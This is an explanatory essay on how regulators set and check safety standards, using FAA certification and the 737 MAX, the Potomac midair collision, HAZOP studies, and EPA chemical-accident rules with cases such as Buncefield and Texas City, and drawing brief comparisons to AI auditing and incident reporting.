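Under a second test, no single failure may cause a catastrophic one. Designers therefore have to provide backups, and engineers must check that the backups don't share a weakness, as the two basement pumps shared a power supply. They look at which systems run through the same part of the aircraft, what a burst tyre or a bird strike could destroy at once, and whether one manufacturing or maintenance error could disable several units.

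The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists agree that pilots will recognise a warning and that the response won't overload them, the analyst may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. In effect, the calculation then gives pilot error a probability of zero. The conclusion can be badly wrong if the specialists misjudge what a real crew would do.

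### How past accidents produced the one-in-a-billion limit

British regulators worked out the limit for catastrophic failures in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking this total against every possible hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

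$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Of these three numbers, the first was close to a measurement, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was an assumption that made the work manageable. The FAA adopted the same values in 1982 and still uses them, so it derived its standard for hypothetical failures from observed ones. In its guidance, the agency warns manufacturers that meeting the numerical standard by calculation isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

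Accidents also led the FAA to change the rule itself. The older version, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, required any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to be extremely improbable. In the final rule that replaced it, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that an aircraft could be approved under the older version with a hidden fault that, combined with one more failure, would cause a disaster. The basement pump that had been broken for a month without anyone knowing was a hidden fault of this kind.

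In one of the FAA's worked examples of the new rule, a hidden fault arises four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. The second failure happens once in 10 million hours. Both would therefore occur together about 4 times in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. The design still fails under the new rule, because the chance of the hidden fault being present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that requirement. The rule limits how far a design can rely on a single very small probability estimate being right.

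The revision responded to four recommendations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Two came after the 1994 crash of USAir flight 427, which rolled over after its rudder moved the wrong way. Another came after the 2000 crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, in which a worn part in the tail failed, and the fourth came after a battery fire on a parked Boeing 787 in 2013. An advisory group had agreed on common criteria for hidden faults by 2010. European regulators adopted them in 2020, and the FAA did so in 2024.

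### Three billion hours without a failure

Could a manufacturer confirm the one-in-a-billion figure by flying the aircraft and counting failures? Suppose a failure strikes at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

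$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 per hour. Ruling out rates above 1 in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years, and any design change during that time would weaken the result. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

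The table's other limits are easier to check. Checking the limit for major failures takes only 300,000 hours without one, which a busy fleet flies in days or weeks. The regulators' original limit on all system-related disasters combined, one in 10 million hours, is also easier to check, since it takes 30 million hours without such a disaster, or two years for the fleet of 5,000. Experience can therefore confirm that airliners as a whole meet a demanding standard, but not that a particular combination of failures is as rare as the manufacturer calculated.

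AI researchers sometimes miss the distinction between a safety target and a measured result. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a proposal for auditing AI systems, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) call the one-in-a-billion standard "an underappreciated engineering marvel". The standard is a target, and engineers show that they have met it mostly by analysis. The paper also cites a measured result, about one accident per two million commercial flights, which is better evidence of what the industry has achieved.

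Complexity limits testing, as time does. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for systems with complex functions because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in. It lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead, a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. This can catch many design mistakes, but it still depends on the team knowing what to require.

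### Downer's argument that crashes did more than calculations

Airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers come to trust dangerous technologies, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that neither tests nor calculations could have shown this in advance. Every test differs from real use in some way, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters. At failure rates of one in a billion, even a very small error in that judgement could make the result meaningless.

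He attributes airliners' reliability to three things. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new airliner resembles aircraft with many millions of hours of service. Investigators examine crashes closely, and the industry corrects the faults they find. Airlines and manufacturers have strong reasons to cooperate, because crashes are public and expensive. He thinks the calculations look accurate mainly because engineers apply them to designs that experience has already corrected.

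Downer calls an accident caused by a reasonable but wrong belief a "rational accident". His main example is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had expected any large crack to open a small flap in the skin and let the air out harmlessly. But glue between the panels had failed, and many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up. The industry then introduced new inspections for ageing aircraft. The accident fits Downer's description imperfectly, because the NTSB put much of the blame on the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to find the damage.

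The best reply is that learning from crashes can't explain why new parts were safe. The Boeing 777, the company's first airliner with electronic flight controls, entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a 777 accident until 2013. If safety came mainly from learning from crashes, more passengers should have died on new types. On this view, the exact probability is the least important product of the analysis. Searching for single failures, shared weaknesses and hidden faults leads engineers to change the design, and the disasters those changes prevent leave no record.

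Downer could answer that the 777's controls were less new than they looked, because Airbus had already flown passengers with electronic controls for seven years. That seems right, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the analysis contributed little. Engineers use hazard assessments to apply the lessons of old accidents to new designs, and it is hard to see how else they would apply a lesson about one aircraft's rudder to another's wiring. The disagreement matters most for a new function with no close equivalent in service, because engineers then have little experience with which to correct the assessment.

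### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 first flew in 1967 and has changed more gradually than most airliners. For the MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing. In some nose-high manoeuvres, this made the control column easier to pull than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

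The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and needed signals from two different kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the tail has less effect, and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also removed the need for the second signal, so MCAS could activate based on a single vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. If the vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, stop when the pilot corrected it, wait five seconds and push again.

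Boeing had considered unwanted activation and classified it as major in normal flight, according to a September 2019 NTSB report on the assumptions behind the certification. The prohibition on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed Boeing to rely on one vane.

Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, respond within about four seconds, and use a known procedure for a tail that moves on its own. It also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each in turn. Its engineers tested this in a simulator by making the tail move, but they did not simulate the failed vane. A failed vane also makes the captain's control column shake, as a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and brings up false warnings about speed and altitude. The crews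 in the accidents therefore had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single one Boeing had tested.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was an optimistic estimate of pilots' response time. In its September 2020 final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The alert meant to warn pilots when the two vanes gave different readings did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

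Boeing correctly judged how rarely a false vane reading would set off MCAS, but underestimated how severe that failure would be. When regulators grounded the fleet, it had flown about a million hours, and the failure had occurred on two aircraft. That is about one per 500,000 hours, well within the limit of one per 100,000 for a major failure. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule would have forbidden a design that depended on one vane.

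The 737 MAX case supports both Downer and his critics. The flaw was in a new function on a very stable design, as Downer would expect. But the failure also combined known faults in a new way, since birds and ground equipment had been damaging angle-of-attack vanes for decades. An ordinary hazard analysis could have caught it if the analysts had examined the assumption about how pilots would respond more carefully.

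### Nineteen weeks between two crashes

The 737 MAX that crashed while flying for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, had the same problem the night before. On 28 October 2018 mechanics fitted a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly, but the pilots, helped by a third who was riding in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and flew on. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report of October 2019, the crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the shaking column nor the moving tail. Mechanics therefore treated the problem as faulty speed and altitude readings and cleared the aircraft to fly.

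On the next morning's flight, the captain corrected MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon had flight data showing the false vane reading and the tail's repeated movements. Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise the symptoms and reminded pilots of the procedure, but neither notice named MCAS.

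According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years, if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix because it considered its instructions to pilots sufficient in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how an estimate of 15 crashes could seem tolerable in the short run. The FAA assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, 15 crashes means one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were flying in the 19 weeks after the first crash, which adds up to some 110 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash in that time was only

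$$\frac{110}{9{,}600} \approx 1.1\%$$

Whether even 1.1% was acceptable is debatable, since the crash of a full airliner kills well over a hundred people. The estimate was also doubtful because the FAA again relied on pilots, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would handle the failure correctly. By then, two crews were known to have faced it. One had survived with a third pilot's help, and the other had died. Neither had received the new instructions, so the FAA had some reason to expect better from later crews, but little evidence for a figure as high as 99%.

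The third crew to face the failure was on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The pilots switched off the tail motor, as instructed. At the aircraft's high speed they couldn't move the tail back with the hand wheel, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. American and French investigators later said that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of engine power and speed. Even if they are right, the assumption about pilots had not allowed for such mistakes.

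If 99% of crews really could cope, the chance that at least two of the first three would crash was

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,400. Three cases are very few, but they are enough to reject an assumption this far from the record. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after most other regulators had already done so. It lifted the ban 20 months later, once Boeing had made MCAS compare both vanes and act only once per event, with less force than the pilot could apply. The FAA also required simulator training. Boeing could have made the main change, using the second vane, before the first flight.

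Congress ordered further changes to certification in a 2020 law. As a result, manufacturers now have to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The FAA also advises them to consider what happens if the crew does not respond in time, and to change the system or the task if necessary. It still does not ask them to calculate the probability of pilot error.

### Reporting without punishment

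Airlines can learn from near misses only if someone reports them, and pilots have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

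The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes the names. The FAA usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents copy this arrangement.

Analysts can use the reports to construct hypothetical accidents as well as to study real ones. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to combine factors from such reports into accidents that have not happened. In one report it reproduces, a crew landed safely after a warning about the wing's slats, and the maintenance log already contained two entries for the same problem. One version of the method scores a combination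 higher if parts of it have occurred before. The paper tests realism by measuring similarity to reports that the models had not seen, which is sensible for a tool meant to suggest plausible scenarios but favours failures that resemble past ones.

Mascia and colleagues distinguish this work from the hazard assessment for certification, which covers the aircraft and its systems. They study how weather, controllers, airspace and crews interact. Two aircraft that work perfectly can still collide, and certification rule 25.1309 does little to prevent that.

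### A helicopter route under an airliner's path

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet was approaching Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac River from Washington. The controller asked the crew to switch runways, and they agreed. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the river on a published route that crossed the path to the new runway. The aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard them died.

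*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), describes how the safeguards failed. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception cut out the word "circling", which would have told them the jet was going to turn. An instructor on the helicopter said he could see the jet and asked to stay clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. Twenty seconds before the collision, just after an automatic alert, the controller asked again whether the crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

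The controller was also handling both airplanes and helicopters, with up to 12 aircraft to watch, although enough staff were on duty to separate the two jobs. A subtler cause, according to Homendy, was the controller's expectation that helicopter pilots would keep clear of airliners by eye. Controllers at the airport had often let them do so, and it had always worked. Each success strengthened that expectation, which made a developing conflict harder to notice.

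These successes included many near misses. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents the NTSB's count, which depends heavily on what qualifies as a near miss.

| Evidence near the airport | Average number |
|---|---|
| Written reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Automatic instructions to airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
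| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

After the preliminary report, Daleo, a writer for the magazine FLYING, put the total at over 15,000 near misses between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. That is about 385 a month, which matches the loosest distance measure in the table. Price noted that early and later estimates conflicted and there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The count of 15,000 is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself, but 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet should have been alarming under any definition.

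An analyst could have treated that figure, which amounts to about 67 encounters a year, much as the NRC treats reactor precursors. If one in 1,000 encounters ended in a collision, there would be a collision about every 15 years on average. The one in 1,000 is invented, and a real analysis would have to estimate it from speeds, angles and how often pilots see each other in time. But even a fraction ten times smaller would imply one collision every 150 years at a single airport, which is a lot for a preventable accident that could kill everyone on an airliner.

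No single organisation had all the information about near misses. The FAA's systems recorded the distances between aircraft, but staff did not use some of these systems to track close encounters. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacted to a helicopter, the helicopter's operator did not learn about it. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. On the route, 49% of helicopters exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. The Army's own safety records contained no near misses around the airport, so anyone who read only those records would have thought a collision there was a hypothetical failure.

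A working group on helicopter traffic had put the evidence together and proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. Price also reported that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. Confidential reporting can protect people who report concerns, but managers may still fail to act on their reports.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Some helicopter operators had wrongly believed that the route's altitude limits kept them apart from airliners. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but its designers had disabled the instructions to climb or descend at such low altitudes. A newer system could have given the airline crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB's full report, *Midair Collision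 over the Potomac River* (2026), also covers the limits of looking out for other aircraft, especially through night vision goggles.

The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first in its probable cause, then the agency's failure to regularly review the route and the available data and to act on recommendations. The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots' eyesight to keep traffic moving. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days of the collision, and in March 2025 it permanently closed the stretch of the route where the collision happened.

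## Chemical plants: a US rule that requires both a worst case and an accident history

In the United States, the owner of a plant that holds large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a document describing both the worst release the plant could have and every harmful release of the past five years. Some recent AI laws also ask for both risk assessments and incident reports. Most of the chemical plants covered by the EPA rule must also carry out a hazard analysis, and the best-known method came from a British chemical company in the 1960s.

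### How a HAZOP works

In 1963 a division of ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company, was designing a plant to make phenol. According to Trevor Kletz, who later became the division's safety adviser, three people met three days a week for four months to review the drawings. They started with a general technique for questioning designs, in which they asked what alternatives there were, and changed it to ask how the plant might depart from what its designers intended. This became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the method behind the 436 actions at the fertilizer plant Leveson discusses. An ICI engineer published it in 1974, the year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, killed 28 people.

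A HAZOP team examines one pipe or vessel at a time and first agrees on what it should do. The team then combines a short list of guide words with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure, and asks whether each combination could happen and what it would cause. The table applies the guide words to a pipe that carries cooling water to the jacket around a hypothetical reactor.

| Guide word | What it could mean for the cooling water |
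|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the jacket |
| More | Too much water chills the reactor, and unreacted chemicals build up |
| Less | Water flows too slowly to remove the heat |
| Reverse | Water drains back towards the supply |
| As well as | The water carries rust that clogs the jacket |
| Part of | The water lacks the additive that prevents corrosion |
| Other than | Someone opens the wrong valve and steam enters the jacket |

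Suppose the reaction gives off heat and runs at 80°C, with cooling water at 20°C. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction goes about twice as fast for every 10°C rise. If the water stops and the temperature reaches 110°C, the reaction produces heat $2^3 = 8$ times as fast. Turning the water back on might not be enough by then, because the jacket removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water, which has grown only 1.5 times, from 60 to 90 degrees. If it isn't enough, the reactor keeps getting hotter until the chemicals run out or the vessel bursts. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. The team might fill in the line for "no flow" as follows.

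| Cause | Existing safeguard | Weakness | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut stops the pump | A spare pump starts | Both pumps use the same power supply | Give the spare pump its own supply |
| Someone leaves a valve shut after maintenance | A low-flow alarm sounds | The operator may have only minutes to respond | Make low flow shut off the supply of chemicals automatically |
| Dirt blocks the filter | A high-temperature alarm sounds | By then the reaction has already speeded up | Measure the pressure drop across the filter |

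The guide words prompt people to consider failures they might otherwise skip, but the answers depend on what the team knows. Shell's staff at Moerdijk could have discussed every guide word and still judged the heating harmless, given what they believed about their catalyst. A HAZOP team also considers deviations one at a time, so the method is weaker at finding hazards that arise from combinations of them.

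### Emptying a tank in ten minutes

In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the EPA to write rules to prevent such accidents. OSHA, which protects workers, issued its process-safety standard in 1992. The EPA completed its Risk Management Program rule, which also protects the public, in 1996. The current text of the EPA rule is in *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR).

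For the worst case, the owner does not have to explain how the accident would start or estimate its probability. The EPA defines it as the largest release from the failure of a single vessel or pipe that would spread danger the farthest. For a toxic gas, the owner has to assume that everything in the vessel escapes in ten minutes:

$$\text{release rate} = \frac{\text{quantity in the vessel}}{10\ \text{minutes}}$$

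A hypothetical waterworks keeps 2,000 pounds of chlorine in each of two separate containers. The total exceeds the 2,500-pound threshold for chlorine, so the rule applies, but the worst case involves only one container. In that case, chlorine escapes at 200 pounds a minute, or about 1.5 kilograms a second.

The rule also prescribes bad weather: very still air, with a wind of 1.5 metres per second, and the hottest temperature of the past three years. At that wind speed, each metre of the cloud's length contains about 1 kilogram of chlorine. The EPA's danger level for chlorine is 8.7 milligrams per cubic metre. To dilute the cloud that far, the chlorine would have to spread evenly over a cross-section of

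$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{mg per metre}}{8.7\ \text{mg per cubic metre}} \approx 115{,}000\ \text{square metres}$$

which is a wall of air a kilometre wide and 115 metres high. Still air mixes slowly, so the cloud can travel for miles before it becomes that thin. The owner then has to draw a circle with that radius around the plant and estimate how many people live inside it.

Safety equipment counts in this calculation only if it works without power or human action and would survive the accident. A building around the container qualifies, but a water spray that someone has to turn on does not. For a container inside a building, EPA guidance (2013) lets the owner multiply the release rate by 0.55, which lowers it to 110 pounds a minute.

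The owner must also describe at least one alternative scenario for each toxic chemical. It must be more likely than the worst case but still dangerous beyond the fence, unless no such accident is possible. The owner can assume that the weather is typical and that active safety equipment works. At the waterworks, the scenario might be a split hose that leaks 10 pounds a minute until an automatic valve shuts. Owners must consider both their hazard analysis and their accident history when choosing these scenarios, so the rule makes them use observed failures to choose hypothetical ones.

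A process qualifies for the rule's lightest requirements only if its worst case would not reach the public, it has had no accident with serious effects outside the site in the past five years, and its owner has coordinated plans with the local emergency services. A plant with a clean record must therefore still take further precautions if a large release could reach a school.

### How much five clean years can show

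The accident history covers releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or that led to harm, evacuations or sheltering off site. It doesn't have to include releases that dispersed without causing harm. According to the EPA's *Accidental releases from non-covered processes*, it also doesn't have to include accidents in processes that held less than the threshold quantity.

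Most plants have little to report in their accident histories. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), written by a group of former EPA staff, counts 335 reportable accidents with effects outside the site between 2014 and 2023. The rule covers about 12,000 plants, so there was about one such accident per 360 plant-years. If the accidents were spread evenly, about 1 plant in 70 would have one in its five-year history.

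An individual plant's clean record is weak evidence of safety. Five years without an accident rules out only rates above three accidents in five years, by the same calculation as for aircraft failures. A plant that poisons its neighbours once every 20 years on average has a 78% chance of a clean five-year record. Combining records from thousands of plants gives much more information, but an owner can't use the combined rate to tell whether a particular valve is about to fail.

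Near misses fall under a different part of the law. Both OSHA and the EPA require a hazard analysis to identify "any previous incident which had a likely potential for catastrophic consequences", in the EPA's wording. This duty has no five-year limit and applies even if no one was hurt. The EPA rule also requires owners to investigate incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. This resembles how nuclear regulators treat precursors, except that chemical plants don't have to calculate how close the incident came to disaster.

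### Buncefield: an explosion that planners had ruled out

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At about 3 a.m., the level gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to keep its test lever in the right position. Petrol poured over the top for more than 20 minutes, breaking into droplets as it fell and forming a low cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded at 6:01 a.m.

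No one died, mainly because it was early on a Sunday morning, but 43 people were injured. More than 20 tanks caught fire, and the total cost was close to £1 billion. The official investigation board estimated that the pressure in nearby car parks reached 700 to 1,000 millibars. A standard method of the time would have given 20 to 50 millibars for a vapour cloud in such an open space, and that figure was at least 14 times too low. Researchers later concluded that trees and bushes along a lane had probably accelerated the flame.

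The people who planned for accidents at the depot had treated a large fire as the worst credible event. But overflowing petrol tanks had already caused vapour explosions, including at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, at Naples in 1985 and at Jacksonville, Florida, in 1993. The size of the blast surprised experts, but a search of foreign accident records would have found these earlier explosions.

The depot's staff also had a warning about the gauge. According to British regulators, it had stuck 14 times since the end of August 2005. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always log the fault. With a proper record, a HAZOP team asking about "more level" would have had good reason to doubt the gauge and check its backup switch.

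The American rule's worst case would have avoided the judgement that went wrong at Buncefield, because the owner of a flammable substance must assume that its vapour explodes, whether or not anyone finds this plausible. However, the rule exempts petrol stored for use as motor fuel, so the owner of an identical depot in the United States would not have had to do the worst-case calculation for its petrol.

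### Texas City: eight earlier releases

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol when they overfilled a tall tower. The gauge showed the liquid level below 3 metres and falling, when it was actually nearly 50 metres. The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and reached a drum with a chimney open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the chimney, and the vapour exploded, probably when it reached a truck with its engine running. Fifteen people died, all in or near temporary offices close to the drum, and about 180 were injured.

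The US Chemical Safety Board published its findings on the accident in 2007. The same drum had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. In most earlier start-ups, the liquid in the tower had also risen too high. BP had not investigated most of these events, and its hazard analyses of the unit had not properly examined what would happen if the tower overflowed.

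The refinery had to follow both the OSHA and the EPA rules. An earlier release that hurt nobody and did no significant damage did not belong in the five-year history. BP should still have considered it in the hazard analysis, because a cloud of flammable vapour at a refinery could clearly cause a catastrophe. The requirement to study near misses did not work because the company did not carry it out well and no regulator made it improve in time.

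BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had also passed up several chances to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Engineers at both companies knew that an open chimney was the worse design. The hypothetical accident and its precursors were both reasons to connect a flare, but the owners still did not pay for it.

### Reactive chemicals: 167 accidents and two lists

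In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board examined reactive accidents as a class to see whether the rules covered the right hazards. These accidents happen when chemicals decompose, react uncontrollably or react violently with each other. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, the Board's report, drew on more than 40 sources and found 167 serious cases in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 were fatal, with 108 deaths in all.

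More than half of the accidents involved chemicals that neither agency's process-safety rules covered. OSHA's list had 137 entries, including 38 chosen because they were highly reactive. OSHA had chosen those 38 using a 1975 edition of ratings meant for firefighters, which describe how stable a substance is by itself. The EPA had listed no chemicals for reactivity because it could not find a technically sound way to define the category.

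The Board argued that no list of single substances could work well, because the danger often comes from a combination or from the conditions in the plant. At a leather factory in Michigan in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the "pickle acid" that usually arrived on his shift. He had the driver unload it into the pickle acid tank, where the two chemicals reacted to form hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list. Labour unions had proposed adding all the chemicals with lower reactivity ratings, but even that list would have covered fewer than half of the 167 accidents.

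The hazards were rarely new. In over 90% of the accidents, the dangerous reaction was already documented in literature available to the industry. Information about causes existed for only 37 accidents, and one of those (3%) involved a previously unknown hazard. With such a small sample, the true share could be as high as 14%, and the 37 were not a random selection. The Board also warned against using its data to estimate accident rates or trends. Even so, both figures suggest that plants were having accidents that were new to them but that chemists elsewhere already understood.

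The EPA's accident histories included only a quarter of the reactive accidents between June 1994 and June 1999, largely because the rule did not cover the chemicals involved. When officials use a list of known dangers to decide which accidents to record, the record will tend to make the list look right.

The Board asked OSHA to extend its standard to reactive hazards and to start recording reactive accidents as a category. OSHA chose to raise awareness instead. The Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reports a letter in which the Board's chairman replied that this was not enough. The request about records stayed open for 19 years, until the Board accepted OSHA's response in October 2021 (Chemical Safety Board, *Status Change Summary*, 2021).

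### Did the hazard studies predict the accidents?

Researchers could answer this directly by checking many old HAZOP reports against what later went wrong at the same plants. Such comparisons are rare for chemical plants, partly because companies keep their hazard studies private. Leveson's account of the fertilizer plant compares one study with one accident.

The Chemical Safety Board's figures on the causes of accidents provide indirect evidence. Of the 37 accidents with information on causes, 9 involved a failure to identify a hazard and 16 a failure to evaluate it properly, together more than 60% of the cases. At Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania, for instance, the company knew that hydroxylamine could explode but had not worked out what this meant for its first full-scale batch. An explosion in 1999 killed five people, one of them at a neighbouring business.

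The figures suggest that evaluating a known hazard badly is at least as common a problem as not knowing about it. They don't show that most hazard analyses fail, because here too the accidents that analyses prevent leave no record. They also combine plants that did a bad analysis with plants that did hardly any.

### Kletz on forgetting

Kletz spent much of his later career arguing that companies learn from accidents and then forget them. He set out the case in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993). After a serious accident, a company changes its equipment or instructions. Over the next ten years or so, the people who remember the accident move to other jobs or retire. A new manager then finds a valve that seems unnecessary or a rule that slows down work and removes it without knowing why it is there, and the accident happens again.

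Kletz proposed simple remedies. He wanted companies to write the reason for each safety rule next to the rule, with an account of the accident behind it. He also wanted them to find out why equipment was installed before removing it, and to include old accidents in training as well as recent ones.

His evidence was a large collection of accidents that had recurred. It shows that companies forget but not how often, because a company that remembered its accident and avoided a second one would not be in the collection. Some of the best-known repetitions also happened because companies failed to learn from other companies' accidents, not because they forgot their own. For example, in October 2009, less than four years after Buncefield, petrol vapour exploded at depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India, six days apart.

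Under the US rule, observed failures are easier to forget than hypothetical ones. Owners must keep their hazard analyses for the life of the process, but they may discard incident reports after five years, about half the time Kletz thought forgetting took. A hazard analysis can preserve an older accident if the team recorded it, but whether the accident is remembered then depends largely on whether each new team reads the earlier work when it updates the analysis every five years.

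### The rule and the Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The EPA rule has changed direction with each recent administration. *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the Obama administration added duties in 2017, the first Trump administration removed many of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded them in 2024.

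An accident triggers several of the 2024 duties. A plant that has had a reportable accident must hire outside auditors for its next compliance audit and investigate the underlying causes using a recognised method. An oil refinery or chemical manufacturer must also add at least one physical safeguard, or an equally effective measure, unless it can show that this is impracticable. Observed failures would therefore lead to stricter precautions against future ones. Owners do not have to comply with these duties until 10 May 2027, and they may never have to.

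On 24 February 2026 the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed changing many of the 2024 provisions, including those on safer technology and outside audits. The agency wants to reduce costs and duplication and bring its rule closer to OSHA's, according to *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. The rule was still a proposal on 7 August, when the law firm Spencer Fane summarised it in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The worst-case calculation and the five-year accident history date from the 1990s, before the 2024 changes.

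The EPA's case for the proposal relies partly on a fall in accidents between 2014 and 2023. The Environmental Protection Network objects that these years came before the main 2024 duties took effect. But that timing also helps the EPA, because it means accidents fell without the new duties. The weakness in the agency's argument is that ten years of mostly moderate accidents provide little evidence about a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, the kind of event that led Congress to order the rule.

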